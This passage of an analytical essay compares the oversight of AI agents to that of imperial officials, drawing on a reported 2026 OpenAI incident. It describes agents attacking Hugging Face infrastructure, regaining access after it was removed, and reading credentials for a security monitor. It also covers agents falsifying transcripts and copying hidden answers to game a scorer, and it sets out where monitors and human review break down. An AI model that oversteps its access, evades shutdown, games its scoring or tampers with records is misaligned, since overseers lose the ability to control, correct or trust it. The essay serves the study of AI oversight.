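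The action that matters is hard to recognize. The OpenAI agents' first messages to one another in May were harmless requests for a missing file, and a rule based on reversibility would probably have allowed them.

In batch review, a person reads a sample of the agent's actions afterwards. A reviewer who reads a random tenth of them has a 10 per cent chance of seeing a single harmful action and an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one of twenty. Batch review is therefore better for finding repeated harmful behaviour than for preventing one disastrous act. The reviewer also has to recognize the harmful action, and the experiment with 36 participants suggests that this is far from certain.

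Automated monitors, which are often AI models themselves, can examine all of an agent's actions and written reasoning as it works. OpenAI has extended this monitoring to more of its training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. For severe alerts it pages staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, staff would have needed a good reason to continue the June test, which they let run because they saw no need to stop it. Even so, if the notification and the decision each took the full 30 minutes, agents working at July's average pace would exchange about 550 more messages and files.

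A rule like this works only if false alarms are fairly rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of harmful actions and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it would flag nine harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Staff who paused work at every flag would do so more than a hundred times for each harmful action caught, and would soon look for reasons not to. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and training them to recognize fatigue, and want developers to add deliberate friction at important moments. These measures would help tired reviewers but would not reduce the number of alarms.

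Regulators are even further from the agents than the companies' own staff. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that occasional oversight under the European Union's AI Act does not equip officials to supervise agents or intervene when necessary. The act has rules on logging and human oversight for high-risk systems, but Nannini, Smith and colleagues conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the act's requirements if its behaviour changes in ways that nobody can trace. They add that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents. Australia is considering a law that would make companies report AI-related security incidents, which would at least limit how long they could spend establishing the facts before reporting.

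### How far the comparison with empire holds

AI agents resemble men on the spot most closely in their discretion. Their overseers set a goal and leave them to choose the means, and sometimes the goal conflicts with the limits set on them. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever answered correctly. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Hastings had sent Raffles to find a port while avoiding a quarrel with the Dutch, which may also have been impossible. In some of their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task, but they went ahead.

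Overseers also depend on records that an agent may be able to alter. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These findings are hard to reconcile, and Wijk and colleagues had not read OpenAI's report when they wrote theirs. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive people. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, whereas Napier was keeping Outram's notes from his own superior.

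An agent's gains can also be hard to give up. If a company's agent rewrites a program without permission and other staff build on the new version, restoring the old one becomes harder every week, much as withdrawing from Singapore did. The Hugging Face attack is a poor example of this, because it did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI instead had to give up the model most responsible. It stopped using that model and stopped work on others derived from it, but kept it in restricted storage.

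The comparison is weakest on motive. AI agents don't seek titles or prize money, but training can encourage disobedience much as selective ratification did. OpenAI found that during training one agent copied a hidden answer instead of working it out, and received a high score. The training process then adjusted the model to make such behaviour more likely. Nobody at OpenAI had decided to reward cheating, whereas ministers who gave a disobedient general a title knew what he had done.

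A company can also switch off software without relying on its obedience, whereas London had to hope that Frere would obey a letter. OpenAI still had difficulty stopping its agents. Staff removed the agents' unauthorized access on 5 July, but the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. After the attack, OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole family of models by 23 July, then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

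Because software can be copied, researchers can repeat an incident under different conditions. OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, and found that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI produced this result itself, for a situation it already knew about. But copying also meant that OpenAI had to deal with hundreds of agents at once.

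Complete logs are a great advantage over a governor's dispatches, but someone has to review them. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of records, and that AI models did much of the reading. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. A company can sometimes reverse the damage by restoring a system from a backup, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a stolen document.

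### A faster telegraph or another agent?

The telegraph seems to have made unauthorized conquest rarer, and automated monitors might do the same for unauthorized acts by AI agents. OpenAI wants safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". It claims that its current monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary tests, a separate model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can also give overseers daily access to the kind of private thoughts that Napier recorded in his diary, which ministers in London never had.

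These results probably overstate how well the monitors work. OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods after the incident, specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour that occurred in it. A new kind of misconduct would be a harder test.

Unlike the telegraph, which simply carried messages to ministers, a monitor has to decide what overseers ought to see, so overseers who rely on it have delegated part of their judgement to a second agent. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they handed much of their analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". The agents being watched may also be able to access the monitor. Axios notes that the secrets OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

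How much harm a good monitor prevents still depends on how staff respond to its alarms. If it catches 90 per cent of dangerous acts but staff wrongly dismiss a third of its genuine alarms, they will stop only 60 per cent of all dangerous acts. OpenAI's staff let the test run after an alarm on 27 June, and Derby slowed his own response to Queensland by answering its telegram by post.

Giving some of the work to a monitor can still make oversight easier. The monitor has a narrower job than the agent, and overseers can test it by planting dangerous actions in the records and counting how many it flags. Ministers could not test their informants this thoroughly. But overseers can plant only the dangers they have thought of, and in May 2026 few people at OpenAI would have thought to include a message asking for a missing file.
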